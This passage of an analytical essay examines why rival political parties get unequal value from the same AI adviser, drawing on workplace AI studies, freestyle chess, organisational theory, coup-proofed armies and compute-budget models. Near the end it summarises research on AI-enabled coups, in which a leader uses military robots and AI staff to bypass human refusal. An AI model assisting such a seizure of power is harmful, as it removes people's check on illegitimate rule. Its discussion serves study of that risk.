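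Weaker staff may also be more willing to accept help. In a trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, the customer-service agents with the lowest ratings used AI 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.3 per cent for those with the highest, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

The best explanation for the difference from Kenya is the kind of task. When a customer can't log in, experienced agents already know the solution, and the AI passes it on to everyone else. A shopkeeper who wants more customers has dozens of possible moves, some of them harmful. If five suggestions would change profits by +15, +5, 0, −5 and −15 per cent, an owner who picks at random gains nothing on average, while one who always picks the best gains 15 per cent. If all five would add between 14 and 16 per cent, the owner's choice hardly matters.

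In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, the quality of work rose by 43 per cent among below-average consultants and 17 per cent among the rest. On a business problem designed so that the model would tend to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

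The results also depend on which part of a job the AI leaves to people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial with 40 sales agents, in which a chatbot spoke to customers first and filtered out the uninterested ones. This left the agents with harder conversations, which benefited skilled agents but took unskilled ones longer. A party might see the same split. A model that suggests wording for press releases will help the inexperienced press officer most, but if it does all the leader's routine work, the leader will be left with hard decisions.

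Some people know their work so well that AI slows them down. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares trials in which 4,867 software developers completed 26 per cent more tasks with AI to a trial of 16 experienced developers working on their own mature projects. Those 16 took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be 20 to 24 per cent faster. Today's coding agents are far better, so the slowdown may be out of date. The more lasting lesson is that the experts couldn't tell whether AI was helping them.

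### Handing over part of a decision

More recent experiments have let people choose how much to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants traded chips with one another and could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. When they asked the adviser for an offer, they sent it unchanged 70.6 per cent of the time. But they soon learned to decide for themselves whether to accept other people's offers, perhaps because a yes-or-no decision is simpler and they saw the result sooner. Some of the better bargainers also seem to have chosen not to use the delegate.

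That division of labour is sensible if people are better at judging an offer than at writing one. It would be risky in coalition talks, where a party might not find out for two years that it should have refused an offer.

The order in which people and AI give their opinions also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two methods. In the first, people saw the AI's advice before making a final decision, and they did better than people working alone at every level of skill. In the second, a person and the AI answered separately, and another person settled any disagreement. The second method beat the first by 8 percentage points for low performers and 1.9 for high performers, but it did worse than the first when the person settling disagreements was a low performer. A small party could easily copy it by having its aide write down an answer before opening the chat window.

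AI can also replace some colleagues. *Work Agents* (2026) cites a product innovation experiment where individuals with AI matched teams without it and produced proposals covering both technical and commercial concerns. This is encouraging for a party with one aide, although a rival with a team can use AI too.

### Amateurs who beat grandmasters

The most famous case of skill in using machines comes from chess. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* explains that freestyle players may use computers, books, friends or a grandmaster's help. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large freestyle tournament in June 2005 under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers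 and a strong colleague, 2.5 to 1.5. Some of the grandmasters they entered against were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap that implies odds of more than 300 to one in unaided play.

The amateurs had three ordinary computers and commercial chess programs that anyone could buy. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, didn't reach the quarter-finals.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer promising moves, from experience or because the programs agreed on them, and each analysed different ones. When either found something strong, they compared different programs' evaluations of it. They also knew which kinds of position each program misjudged. In the third game of the final, almost every program recommended a quiet pawn move, but the winners moved their queen instead because it would force Dobrov's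 queen onto a worse square. A few moves later, one program still rated Dobrov's position as slightly better, but the winners went on to win the game.

Their "method" also included months of preparation that their opponents hadn't seen. Stephen had tried out the opening in hundreds of games between programs.

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process (quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he extended this to every field in which people work with machines. One tournament is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and ZackS came only 54th of 112 in a similar event two years later.

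Chess provides firmer evidence that using programs well is a separate skill. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary chess, in chess with computer help, and in tournaments where programs played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. Once programs were involved, ordinary chess skill no longer explained who won, and neither did the programs themselves, since everyone could get good ones. Some people were persistently better at working with the programs, and this ability was unrelated or even negatively related to their ordinary chess skill. A party's best strategist may therefore not be the right person to run its AI adviser.

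### When human help stopped adding strength

The skill lost its value as the programs improved. In June 2007, a program running on 32 processors without human help won the main stage of the sixth freestyle tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). About half of the entrants let their programs play alone, as did five of the ten who qualified for the final, so by that measure human help made no difference. A team of people and machines won the final, but in a large freestyle event in 2017 a program came first and the best human-led entry came third.

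Correspondence chess players can take days over a move and may use any program. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, used to win by out-researching his opponents. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a position in which a respected book and the programs of the time recommended castling, which won a pawn but led to a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

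Programs based on neural networks have made such discoveries very rare. Edwards took the world title with two wins and 14 draws. He spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the games he drew. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. The tournament's other 120 games produced one ordinary decisive result. By 2025, about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments were draws (Nickel, *Not all draws are the same*, 2025).

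### If the adviser is much better than its user

A political adviser could pass the same point, after which its users do best by following it. A simple calculation shows how. Take a choice between two options, and let m be the chance that the model recommends the better one. The user overrules a share c of its wrong recommendations and a share w of its right ones. The user then makes the better choice with probability

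m(1 − w) + (1 − m)c.

In the table, a careful user overrules 50 per cent of the model's mistakes and 10 per cent of its correct answers, while a careless user overrules 30 per cent of each.

| Model alone | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 54% |
| 80% | 82% | 62% |
| 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 70% |

The careful user gets better results than the model alone when the model is right fewer than five times in six, and worse results when it is right more often than that. The gap between the two users stays at 20 points however good the model becomes, as long as each keeps overruling it at their current rates. The gap disappears if both follow the model's recommendations, so a better model removes the advantage of good judgement only if people learn to defer to it.

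Chess players learned how far to trust engines from thousands of scored games. A party leader might see the results of only three elections, and would find it hard to tell whether a model is right 90 or 70 per cent of the time. Leaders also tend to have risen by trusting their own judgement, so they may be slow to defer to a model's.

Chess is also unusual in that the program is given the whole position. A political model may lack a decisive fact, such as the leader's private promise to resign after the vote, and such omissions reduce accuracy more when the model is better. Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time with all the facts, but no better than a coin toss when a decisive one is missing. A user who omits a decisive fact from every fifth question will get the right answer 89 per cent of the time, while a user who does so in every twentieth will get it 97 per cent of the time.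 If the model is right only 60 per cent of the time even with all the facts, the same difference in care raises accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points.

A very good adviser would ask for some of the facts that the user leaves out. Sharp and colleagues also expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to delegate complicated work in ordinary language. But they add that people with few alternatives will probably depend on agents most, which exposes them more to errors and interruptions. A government can ask its civil servants whether the model's advice makes sense, while a political party with one aide may have nobody else to ask.

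Chess also gives both players the same goal, checkmate. By contrast, a party leader who is behind in the polls might ask the model how to win the next election, how to limit the losses, or how to remain leader afterwards. The third question could lead to a plan that keeps popular rivals within the party out of the campaign. Even with excellent advice, the party could still do worse than an opponent whose leader had asked how to win.

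## The organisation that has to carry out the advice

A leader who asks the right question and gets an excellent plan still needs other people to carry it out. In February 2022 the Spanish government wanted parliament to approve a labour law reform, and had a deal with the leaders of a small party from Navarre whose two deputies would give it a narrow majority. Both deputies voted against the reform. It still passed, by 175 votes to 174, because a deputy from the main opposition party voted for it by mistake. Both sides had sound plans that went wrong because deputies didn't vote as agreed, and a better adviser wouldn't have helped either side much.

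### Recognising, taking in and applying

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) is still the standard explanation of why some organisations get more than others from the same outside knowledge. It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to see the value of new outside information, take it in, and use it commercially, and argues that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows.

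People need related knowledge to recognise good advice. Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP, another programming language, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Similarly, a party that gets advice from a model to move money from safe seats to seven marginal ones needs a polling analyst to see the reason for it.

Absorbing advice often depends on a gatekeeper, a person who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues. An aide who runs a party's AI adviser has this role. But colleagues need some background of their own to understand the explanations, and even a brilliant aide can't make up for its absence. Too much shared background also causes trouble, because people who have worked together for years may develop a private language and reject whatever doesn't fit it. This may partly explain why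 American intelligence analysts hardly ever cited their own agencies' prediction market.

To apply advice, people need to know who in the organisation can do what, and many of its unwritten habits. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy this knowledge by hiring consultants or new staff, because much of it is specific to the firm and learned only by working there. A consultant may know how to run a mailing but not know that the client's branch secretaries ignore anything the treasurer hasn't approved.

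An organisation that puts off learning may never catch up. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". The organisation can't tell which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to invest, and the longer it waits, the more it would have to learn.

Language models weaken part of this argument. Cohen and Levinthal themselves say that a firm needs less expertise of its own when outside knowledge is already targeted at its needs. A model can explain a plan in the party's own terms as many times as anyone asks, so it can do much of the gatekeeper's work. It helps much less with the last step, because somebody still has to visit the branch secretaries and talk to them, even if the model's advice accounts for their stubbornness.

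As a rough illustration, suppose a side's benefit is the value of the advice multiplied by the share of it that the side carries out. Suppose also that the government carries out 70 per cent and the opposition 30 per cent. If the shared model improves and its advice is worth 20 points instead of 10, the government's benefit rises from 7 points to 14 and the opposition's from 3 to 6. The gap doubles from 4 points to 8, although both sides still get the same advice.

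### Costs first, gains later

To carry out a larger share of an AI adviser's advice, a party needs what economists call complementary investment, which is everything an organisation must change to make a new technology useful. This includes cleaning the data, training staff, redesigning routines and deciding who may act on the advice without asking the leader.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) notes that factories took a generation to reorganise around electricity. Many early factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

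Their theory explains why productivity can appear to fall when a useful technology arrives. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a month, and the firm moves ten of them to cleaning data and redesigning routines. Output falls to 90 while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. The ten workers are building something valuable, but it doesn't appear in the accounts. A year later all 100 return to production and make 115 units, and productivity seems to jump without any investment. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

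The hidden investment can be far larger than the visible one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a dollar of computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of stock-market value. The margin of error is wide, at roughly $4 to $20, and the link may simply reflect well-run firms buying more computers. Still, the estimate suggests that computers are often the smaller part of the investment. In the version of their paper published in 2021, the researchers counted the hidden investment tied to computers and software and found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure.

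In that theory, the early dip is largely a measurement error. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI also caused real disruption. It used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, so the AI was mostly predictive software, such as programs that spot defects in photographs, rather than language models. Productivity was 1.33 per cent lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use. A method designed to separate cause from effect gave a loss of about 44 per cent, but only for factories on the margin of adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical.

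Factories that got through the dip tended to do well. Among younger plants, each additional standard deviation of AI use went with about 2 per cent more growth in output per worker over the four years. Older plants suffered most of the losses, and about half of their loss was linked to dropping management practices that used to work. A party could make the same mistake by replacing its organisers' weekly meeting with an AI dashboard, if the meeting was where people promised each other to turn up.

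The timing of the dip matters more to a party than to a firm, because voters judge a party on a single day, whereas a firm can make up for a bad year with several good ones. A party should therefore reorganise soon after an election, when it has years to recover. McElheran and colleagues couldn't tell when the gains overtake the losses, but their data cover four years, about the length of a parliamentary term. In countries where the prime minister chooses the election date, a government could also call the vote while its opponents are still in the dip.

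Most organisations haven't yet seen even a dip in productivity. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of the firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions.

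Baslandze and colleagues think that delayed revenue probably explains why the gains are hard to see. That may be too generous to firms that have only bought a subscription. They have avoided the costs of reorganising, but they have little reason to expect the later gains. If the same is true of political parties, a party that does reorganise could gain a large advantage over rivals with the same subscription.

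### Two navies and the aircraft carrier

Armies and navies face a similar problem with new weapons. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. Rich states get an innovation first if it is expensive but fits existing habits, while flexible organisations have the advantage if it is cheap but disruptive.

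The aircraft carrier was expensive and disruptive. Britain had a clear lead in 1918, when it completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck. That year it also transferred the navy's aircraft and pilots to the new Royal Air Force, which had other priorities, and the navy didn't regain full control of them until 1939. The US Navy kept its pilots, set up its own aviation bureau in 1921, and from 1926 had to choose its carrier captains from officers trained in aviation.

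In 1925 the only American aircraft carrier was the Langley, a converted coal ship that operated about 14 planes. Its new commander, Joseph Reeves, had the crew park planes at the front of the deck after landing instead of taking each one below before the next could land. He also gave sailors specialised jobs in moving, fuelling and arming the planes. Within about three years the Langley was operating 42 planes. It was the same slow ship, so nearly all of the improvement came from reorganising the crew's work.

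British carriers continued to take planes below deck and carried fewer of them. This was partly justified because northern seas are rough and the navy expected attacks by bombers from nearby land. Money also mattered, since only Britain, the United States and Japan built large carrier fleets before the war. But when two rivals subscribe to the same AI model, the money needed for the technology makes less difference between them than it did between navies, so Horowitz's theory implies that organisation will matter more.

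### Armies built to prevent coups

Some rulers keep their organisations weak on purpose. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict large exercises, split command between rival chains and discourage officers from talking to each other. These measures make a coup harder to stage, but they also make the army less effective in battle.

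In January 1963 the South Vietnamese army had a very good adviser at the village of Ap Bac. Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, an American, could see most of the battlefield from a small plane circling above it. Well over a thousand government troops with helicopters and armoured vehicles had trapped about 350 guerrillas. Vann wanted paratroopers dropped to the east, the only side still open. The local general, Huynh Van Cao, dropped them to the west, and the guerrillas slipped away during the night. About 80 government soldiers died. President Ngo Dinh Diem had made clear to commanders that heavy casualties would damage their careers, so Cao had good reason to let the enemy escape.

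Diem had reason to fear the army, since his generals overthrew and killed him that November. A ruler in that position may understand military advice and still reject it, because a more capable army would also be more capable of a coup.

Iraq's war with Iran is a better test, because the same ruler changed his methods partway through. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls on some units, mainly in the Republican Guard. He promoted more officers on merit, let them hold large exercises and gave commanders more freedom. These forces retook Faw in less than two days in April 1988. The reforms alone don't explain the victory, because Iraq also used nerve gas and had satellite intelligence from the United States, and Iran was exhausted. In 2011, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt published a statistical comparison of wars between states from 1967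 to 1999. They also found that armies fought worse when their rulers had done more to guard against coups than the opposing side's rulers had.

An autocrat with a first-rate AI adviser could therefore be in Vann's position, with a clear view of the battlefield but nobody willing to move. AI might also make it safer to promote competent officers and let them train together, if a ruler could use it to watch them closely enough to detect a plot. That would remove one of the few handicaps such regimes have, though officers who know software is reading their messages may be no more willing to take risks.

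### Slow approval and few hands

People often say that ruling parties have staff and reach but are slow to approve anything, while small opposition parties decide quickly but lack the people to carry out their decisions. In an invented example, a ruling party and a small opposition party use the same model, and both want to respond to a new report on hospital waiting times. The model cuts research and drafting from four days to 0.2 days. Each volunteer can deliver 200 leaflets a day, and the ruling party has 1,000 volunteers to the opposition's 125.

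| Stage | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | 4 days, cut to 0.2 | 4 days, cut to 0.2 |
| Approval | 6 days | 1 day |
| **Press statement ready** | 10 days, cut to 6.2 | 5 days, cut to 1.2 |
| Leaflets to a million homes | 5 days | 40 days |
| **Leaflet campaign finished** | 15 days, cut to 11.2 | 45 days, cut to 41.2 |

The model saves each party 3.8 days. For a press statement, this makes the opposition about four times as fast as before and the government less than twice as fast. For a leaflet campaign, the saving barely matters to the opposition, which still needs 40 days to reach every home. The government could save more time, five days, by cutting its approval time to the opposition's one day.

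Real parties don't always fit the pattern. On 9 June 2024, President Emmanuel Macron announced the dissolution of the French National Assembly about an hour after polls closed in the European election. He had consulted only a few people and needed nobody's consent. Four left-wing parties that had been quarrelling for months then agreed on an alliance and a joint programme within a week. Speed seems to depend more on how many people can block a decision, and how frightened they are, than on whether a party governs.

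The shortage of people was more visible. The National Rally had to find hundreds of candidates in days, and journalists soon discovered embarrassing statements and photographs from some of their pasts. Its president, Jordan Bardella, admitted that the party had made mistakes in choosing them. The party led the first round but finished third in seats, mainly because more than 200 candidates from other parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against it. A model could have checked the candidates' old posts overnight, but it couldn't have supplied better candidates. Macron's quick decision didn't help him either, as his alliance lost about a third of its seats.

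The evidence from firms is also mixed. McElheran and colleagues note that larger firms have been quicker to adopt AI in many countries, but in their own data younger firms coped with it better. Researchers who study armed groups also often confuse small organisations with young ones. Horowitz uses age to measure how flexible a terrorist group is, on the theory that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international history and security, argue that size is the better measure. A tiny, hundred-year-old opposition party may lack both the staff to carry out a new plan and the flexibility to try one.

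### When ideas pile up

Scientists got good AI advice earlier than most professions, and their experience suggests what happens when ideas become easier to generate. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

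Scientists who saved time by using AI spent some of it checking the output. For 89 per cent of them, checking took more than a tenth of the time saved, and for 46 per cent it took more than a quarter. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall points out that the online panels used for the survey may have included too many frequent AI users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, looked at actual conversations and found that academic scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests.

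A party's capacity to campaign plays the same role as the laboratory. Suppose a party can run one campaign a month and the quality of its proposals follows a bell curve. If it judged them perfectly, its choice from 5 proposals would be on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one, and its choice from 50 would be 2.25 better. Real judgement is imperfect, and if the party's ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with the proposals' true quality, these gains fall to 0.35 and 0.67. Raising the correlation to 0.6 would increase the gain from 5 proposals to 0.70, slightly more than the gain from 50 at the lower correlation.

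Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more generally, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that how quickly AI affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves, though they expect it to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask which of these delays institutions could safely shorten. A party can ask the same about the six days its press statements wait for approval.

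According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies take the opposing view that a sufficiently powerful AI would remove these bottlenecks. That could be right for work that software can do from start to finish. It is harder to see how it would apply to a vote held on a date fixed by law, among people who have already decided not to listen.

### Agents as the missing staff

The best reply on behalf of small parties is that agents can act as well as advise. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason to think there is any human job AI can't learn, including managing other AIs. The agents in Anthropic's office market have already closed deals on their own. A party with one aide could have agents book halls, answer letters, file expenses and draw up volunteer rotas, work that would otherwise need staff it can't afford. The party would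 probably gain more from this than a government that already has people for each job.

Some of the work has to be done in person. In a 1998 experiment with about 30,000 voters in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that a conversation on the doorstep raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among the people reached. Each leaflet sent by post raised it by about half a point. Agents can write the leaflets and plan the canvassers' route, and perhaps they will hold persuasive conversations by phone, but a party still needs canvassers to talk to voters on the doorstep.

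Agents also can't take over legal authority. An agent can draft a motion of no confidence, but only elected members can vote on it. It can keep a candidate's accounts, but British law makes a named person, called an election agent, answerable for the spending. A government has thousands of people who can lawfully sign orders, issue permits and spend public money, while an opposition party has almost none until it wins. Better software can't give the opposition those powers, although it can help it challenge an unlawful order in court.

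Personal loyalty is just as hard to automate. An agent could have called the two deputies from Navarre every morning and warned the Spanish government that they sounded evasive. But members who vote against their own interests often do so because they owe the leader a favour, expect one later or would be ashamed to let down a friend. An AI can record such debts, but members owe them to the leader.

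Armed force depends on the same kind of loyalty. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power in Moscow. They had more troops than they needed, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this protection against coups may not last, because a leader with enough military robots and AI staff would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. The leader would still depend on the people who maintain the robots and control their software, but there could be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army.

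## How the advantages combine, and what would make access more equal

If one party has plenty of compute but few canvassers and its rival has the reverse, the result depends on whether one advantage can make up for the lack of the other. If it can't, each party is limited by the resource it lacks most, and help with anything else is wasted.

### Two factions and one model

Suppose two factions of a party are fighting over its leadership and use the same model. The richer faction has 100 times the other's compute but carries out only 40 per cent of the advice it gets. The disciplined faction carries out 80 per cent. If the two advantages multiply, then

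strength = compute^a × execution,

where a measures how quickly extra compute improves the advice. With a at 0.1, a hundredfold budget makes the advice 1.6 times as valuable, which is less than the disciplined faction gains by carrying out twice as much of it. With a at 0.5, the same budget makes the advice 10 times as valuable. The two factions are equal when a is about 0.15.

Under a weakest-link rule, a faction can use only as much advice as it has the capacity to carry out. Because this rule compares levels, suppose we start with advice worth 50 points for the disciplined faction, and the factions can carry out 80 and 40 points' worth. The richer faction's advice is worth 79 points if a is 0.1, or 500 if a is 0.5.

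Economists describe the cases in between with the elasticity of substitution, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) defines as the ease with which technology and human labour can replace each other. If x is the advice and y the capacity to carry it out, a standard formula is

strength = ((x^ρ + y^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ),

with an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain average and each input can fully replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, it ranks the factions as multiplication does, and a very negative ρ gives the weakest-link rule.

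| Rule | Disciplined faction | Richer faction, a = 0.1 | Richer faction, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 65 | 60 | 270 |
| Multiplication | 40 | 32 | 200 |
| Elasticity of one half | 62 | 53 | 74 |
| Weakest link | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. If a is 0.1, the disciplined faction is ahead under every rule. If a is 0.5, the richer faction is ahead under every rule except the last, where its extra compute doesn't raise its score. But the disciplined faction also needs valuable advice. If its advice were worth only 10 points, it would lose under the weakest-link rule too, scoring 10 to the richer faction's 16 even with a at 0.1.

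### When one advantage can replace another

Real contests mix these rules. Compute and private data can sometimes replace each other. In *RevengeBench* (2026), models wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent over five rounds, with or without information about the opponent's strategy. The information helped weaker models more, because strong models found good counter-strategies by playing without it. A party facing a single confidence vote has only one round, so it has less chance to make up for missing information with skill, and compute can't supply a secret that only the other side's whips know.

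Compute and judgement are closer to the weakest-link case. The earlier calculation with an imperfect verifier showed that further attempts don't help once a party can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones.

The success of a plan also tends to depend on its weakest part. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that economists call one version of this the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version, every part has to work for the whole to work. If a party's compute, scaffold, data and execution each have a 90 per cent chance of being good enough, all four are good enough 66 per cent of the time. If three of them have a 99 per cent chance and the fourth has a 50 per cent chance, all four are good enough only 49 per cent of the time.

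*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) applies a weakest-link rule to work done as a sequence of steps. In their theory, the gain from AI depends on whether the steps it can do are next to each other, because it can then do several in a row without handing the work back to a person. A party whose agents research, draft and check a leaflet without stopping for approval should therefore gain more than a party that has an official approve each stage, even if the agents do the same work.

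### What is known about the value of a

The earlier odds formula for games gives some idea of a, which corresponds to the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. This value was between 0.2 and 0.3 for the chess program Stockfish 14 and about 1 for the much weaker Fruit.

Both values are above 0.15, so if politics were like chess and the advantages multiplied, the richer faction would win. Studies of less tidy work suggest lower values, at least for large budgets. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models. Extra tokens raised scores on easier tasks, but on harder ones the agents used them to refine their initial strategy. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few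 thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

The value of using more tokens also differs by subject. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models that attempted hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, while all six that answered medical questions had levelled off by 16,000.

None of this establishes the value of *a* for politics. It is probably well above zero for checking a plan against the rules of procedure and close to zero for deciding which issue to fight an election on. The formula also assumes that carrying out twice as much advice doubles a party's strength, which nobody has measured either.

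### Whether a lead feeds on itself

A party that wins office gets the ministries' data and usually more donations, and every campaign leaves it with records of which messages worked. Sharp and colleagues describe a commercial equivalent in which a dominant firm's private data improves its agents, better agents attract more users, and those users produce more data.

Whether such a loop keeps widening the gap between rivals depends on how much each turn adds. Suppose a is 0.5, both sides execute equally well, and each side's next budget is proportional to its strength in the last election. A budget ratio of 100 to 1 falls to 10 to 1, then 3.2 to 1, then 1.8 to 1 over the next three elections. If budgets instead rise with the cube of strength, a ratio of only 2 to 1 grows to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10. The cube has some basis in politics. In British elections, the ratio of the two main parties'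 seats used to be roughly the cube of the ratio of their votes, and seats bring offices, attention and sometimes public money.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds the milder outcome in an economic model, where diminishing returns to data outweigh the feedback loop. That result is reassuring in general, but less so for elections, where a small lead can win control of the whole government.

Copying also closes gaps. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries developing AI, one of which is behind. The follower copies faster when it is further behind, but closes the last of the gap slowly because it then depends on its own research, which needs compute. A follower that couldn't copy anything would need half the leader's compute to keep pace. Parties might follow a similar path. An opposition can copy a rival's scaffold and leaflet style within weeks, but then stall because it lacks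 the rival's ten years of whips' notes.

Falling prices and saturation help the poorer side too, mainly with tasks that have a fixed standard. Rivals can also damage each other's loops. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how a state can build up its own AI resources while degrading an adversary's. A rival might do comparable damage to a small party by hiring its only good programmer.

Voters also limit an incumbent's advantage. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam found that governments in established democracies lose a little over 2 percentage points of the vote per term on average, which political scientists call the cost of ruling. Help from an AI adviser has to offset that loss before the governing party gains anything. Voters can impose this limit only where elections are fair enough for governments to lose.

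### A test of symmetric access

Since equal formal terms can hide large differences, a more practical test of symmetric access would compare six things.

| What to compare | Access is equal if | What can hide a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Both can spend the same amount per question at the same prices | Counting tokens without their prices |
| Speed | Both have the same rate limits and wait equally long on the busiest night | An older account with higher limits |
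| Tools | Both can use the same search, agents and software connections | Features that only large customers get |
| Data rights | Both receive public records on the same day in the same readable format | Ministers who see the figures before publication |
| Confidentiality | Neither can obtain the other's questions | A server that the government controls |
| Trained staff | Both sides' staff do about equally well on the same practice tasks | Counting people who have attended a course |

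Both sides should have equal rights to any data the state publishes or supplies to parties, but neither should have to hand over its own canvassing notes. British law already gives registered parties free copies of the full electoral register.

Token budgets are hard to compare by count alone, because reading and writing can have different prices. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) therefore weights tokens by price. GPT-5.4 Mini costs $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, so a token read counts as about 0.17 of a token written. A party that uses 58 million tokens in the pilot's proportions pays about $47, while a rival that splits the same total evenly between reading and writing pays about $152.

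Two parties can spend the same amount and still give their models unequal information. *Context Scaling* (2026) distinguishes compute used for reasoning from investment in the model's access to information, such as retrieval, memory and tools. It notes that a million tokens of static documents may add little of use. An auditor should therefore compare results as well as spending. Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between free and premium agents on a standard set of tasks, and the same method would work for comparing two parties' accounts.

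Swapping accounts would show how much of the gap between two rivals comes from their accounts and how much from their staff. Suppose the government's and the opposition's staff each answer questions about past parliamentary votes, first on their own account and then on the other side's, with different questions each time and all private files removed. In a hypothetical result, the government's staff score 80 on their own account and 70 on the opposition's, while the opposition's staff score 65 on the government's account and 55 on their own. The government's account then adds 10 points and its staff add 15, so equalising the accounts would close 10 points of the 25-point gap.

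### Grants and public compute

The simplest remedy is to pay for the weaker side's compute. A government could give every party the same amount, which would reduce the ratio between their budgets without limiting anyone. In the earlier comparison, one party had $1,000 a month for compute and the other had $52,800. A monthly grant of $20,000 to each would reduce the ratio from 53 to about 3.5. The richer side's advantage in strength would fall from 7.3 times to 1.9 times if a is 0.5, and from 1.5 times to 1.1 times if a is 0.1.

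Many countries already subsidise opposition parties. Britain has helped fund their parliamentary work since 1975, and it also divides £2 million a year among parties with at least two sitting MPs to help them develop policy. If policy advisers used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in November, that £2 million would cover the AI use of about four advisers across all the parties.

A public office could also run the model itself. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office does something similar for economic advice. Since 2012 it has calculated the cost of policies for any member of parliament, and outside election campaigns members can ask it to keep their requests secret. An office like this could buy compute in bulk and employ the engineers that a small party can't afford.

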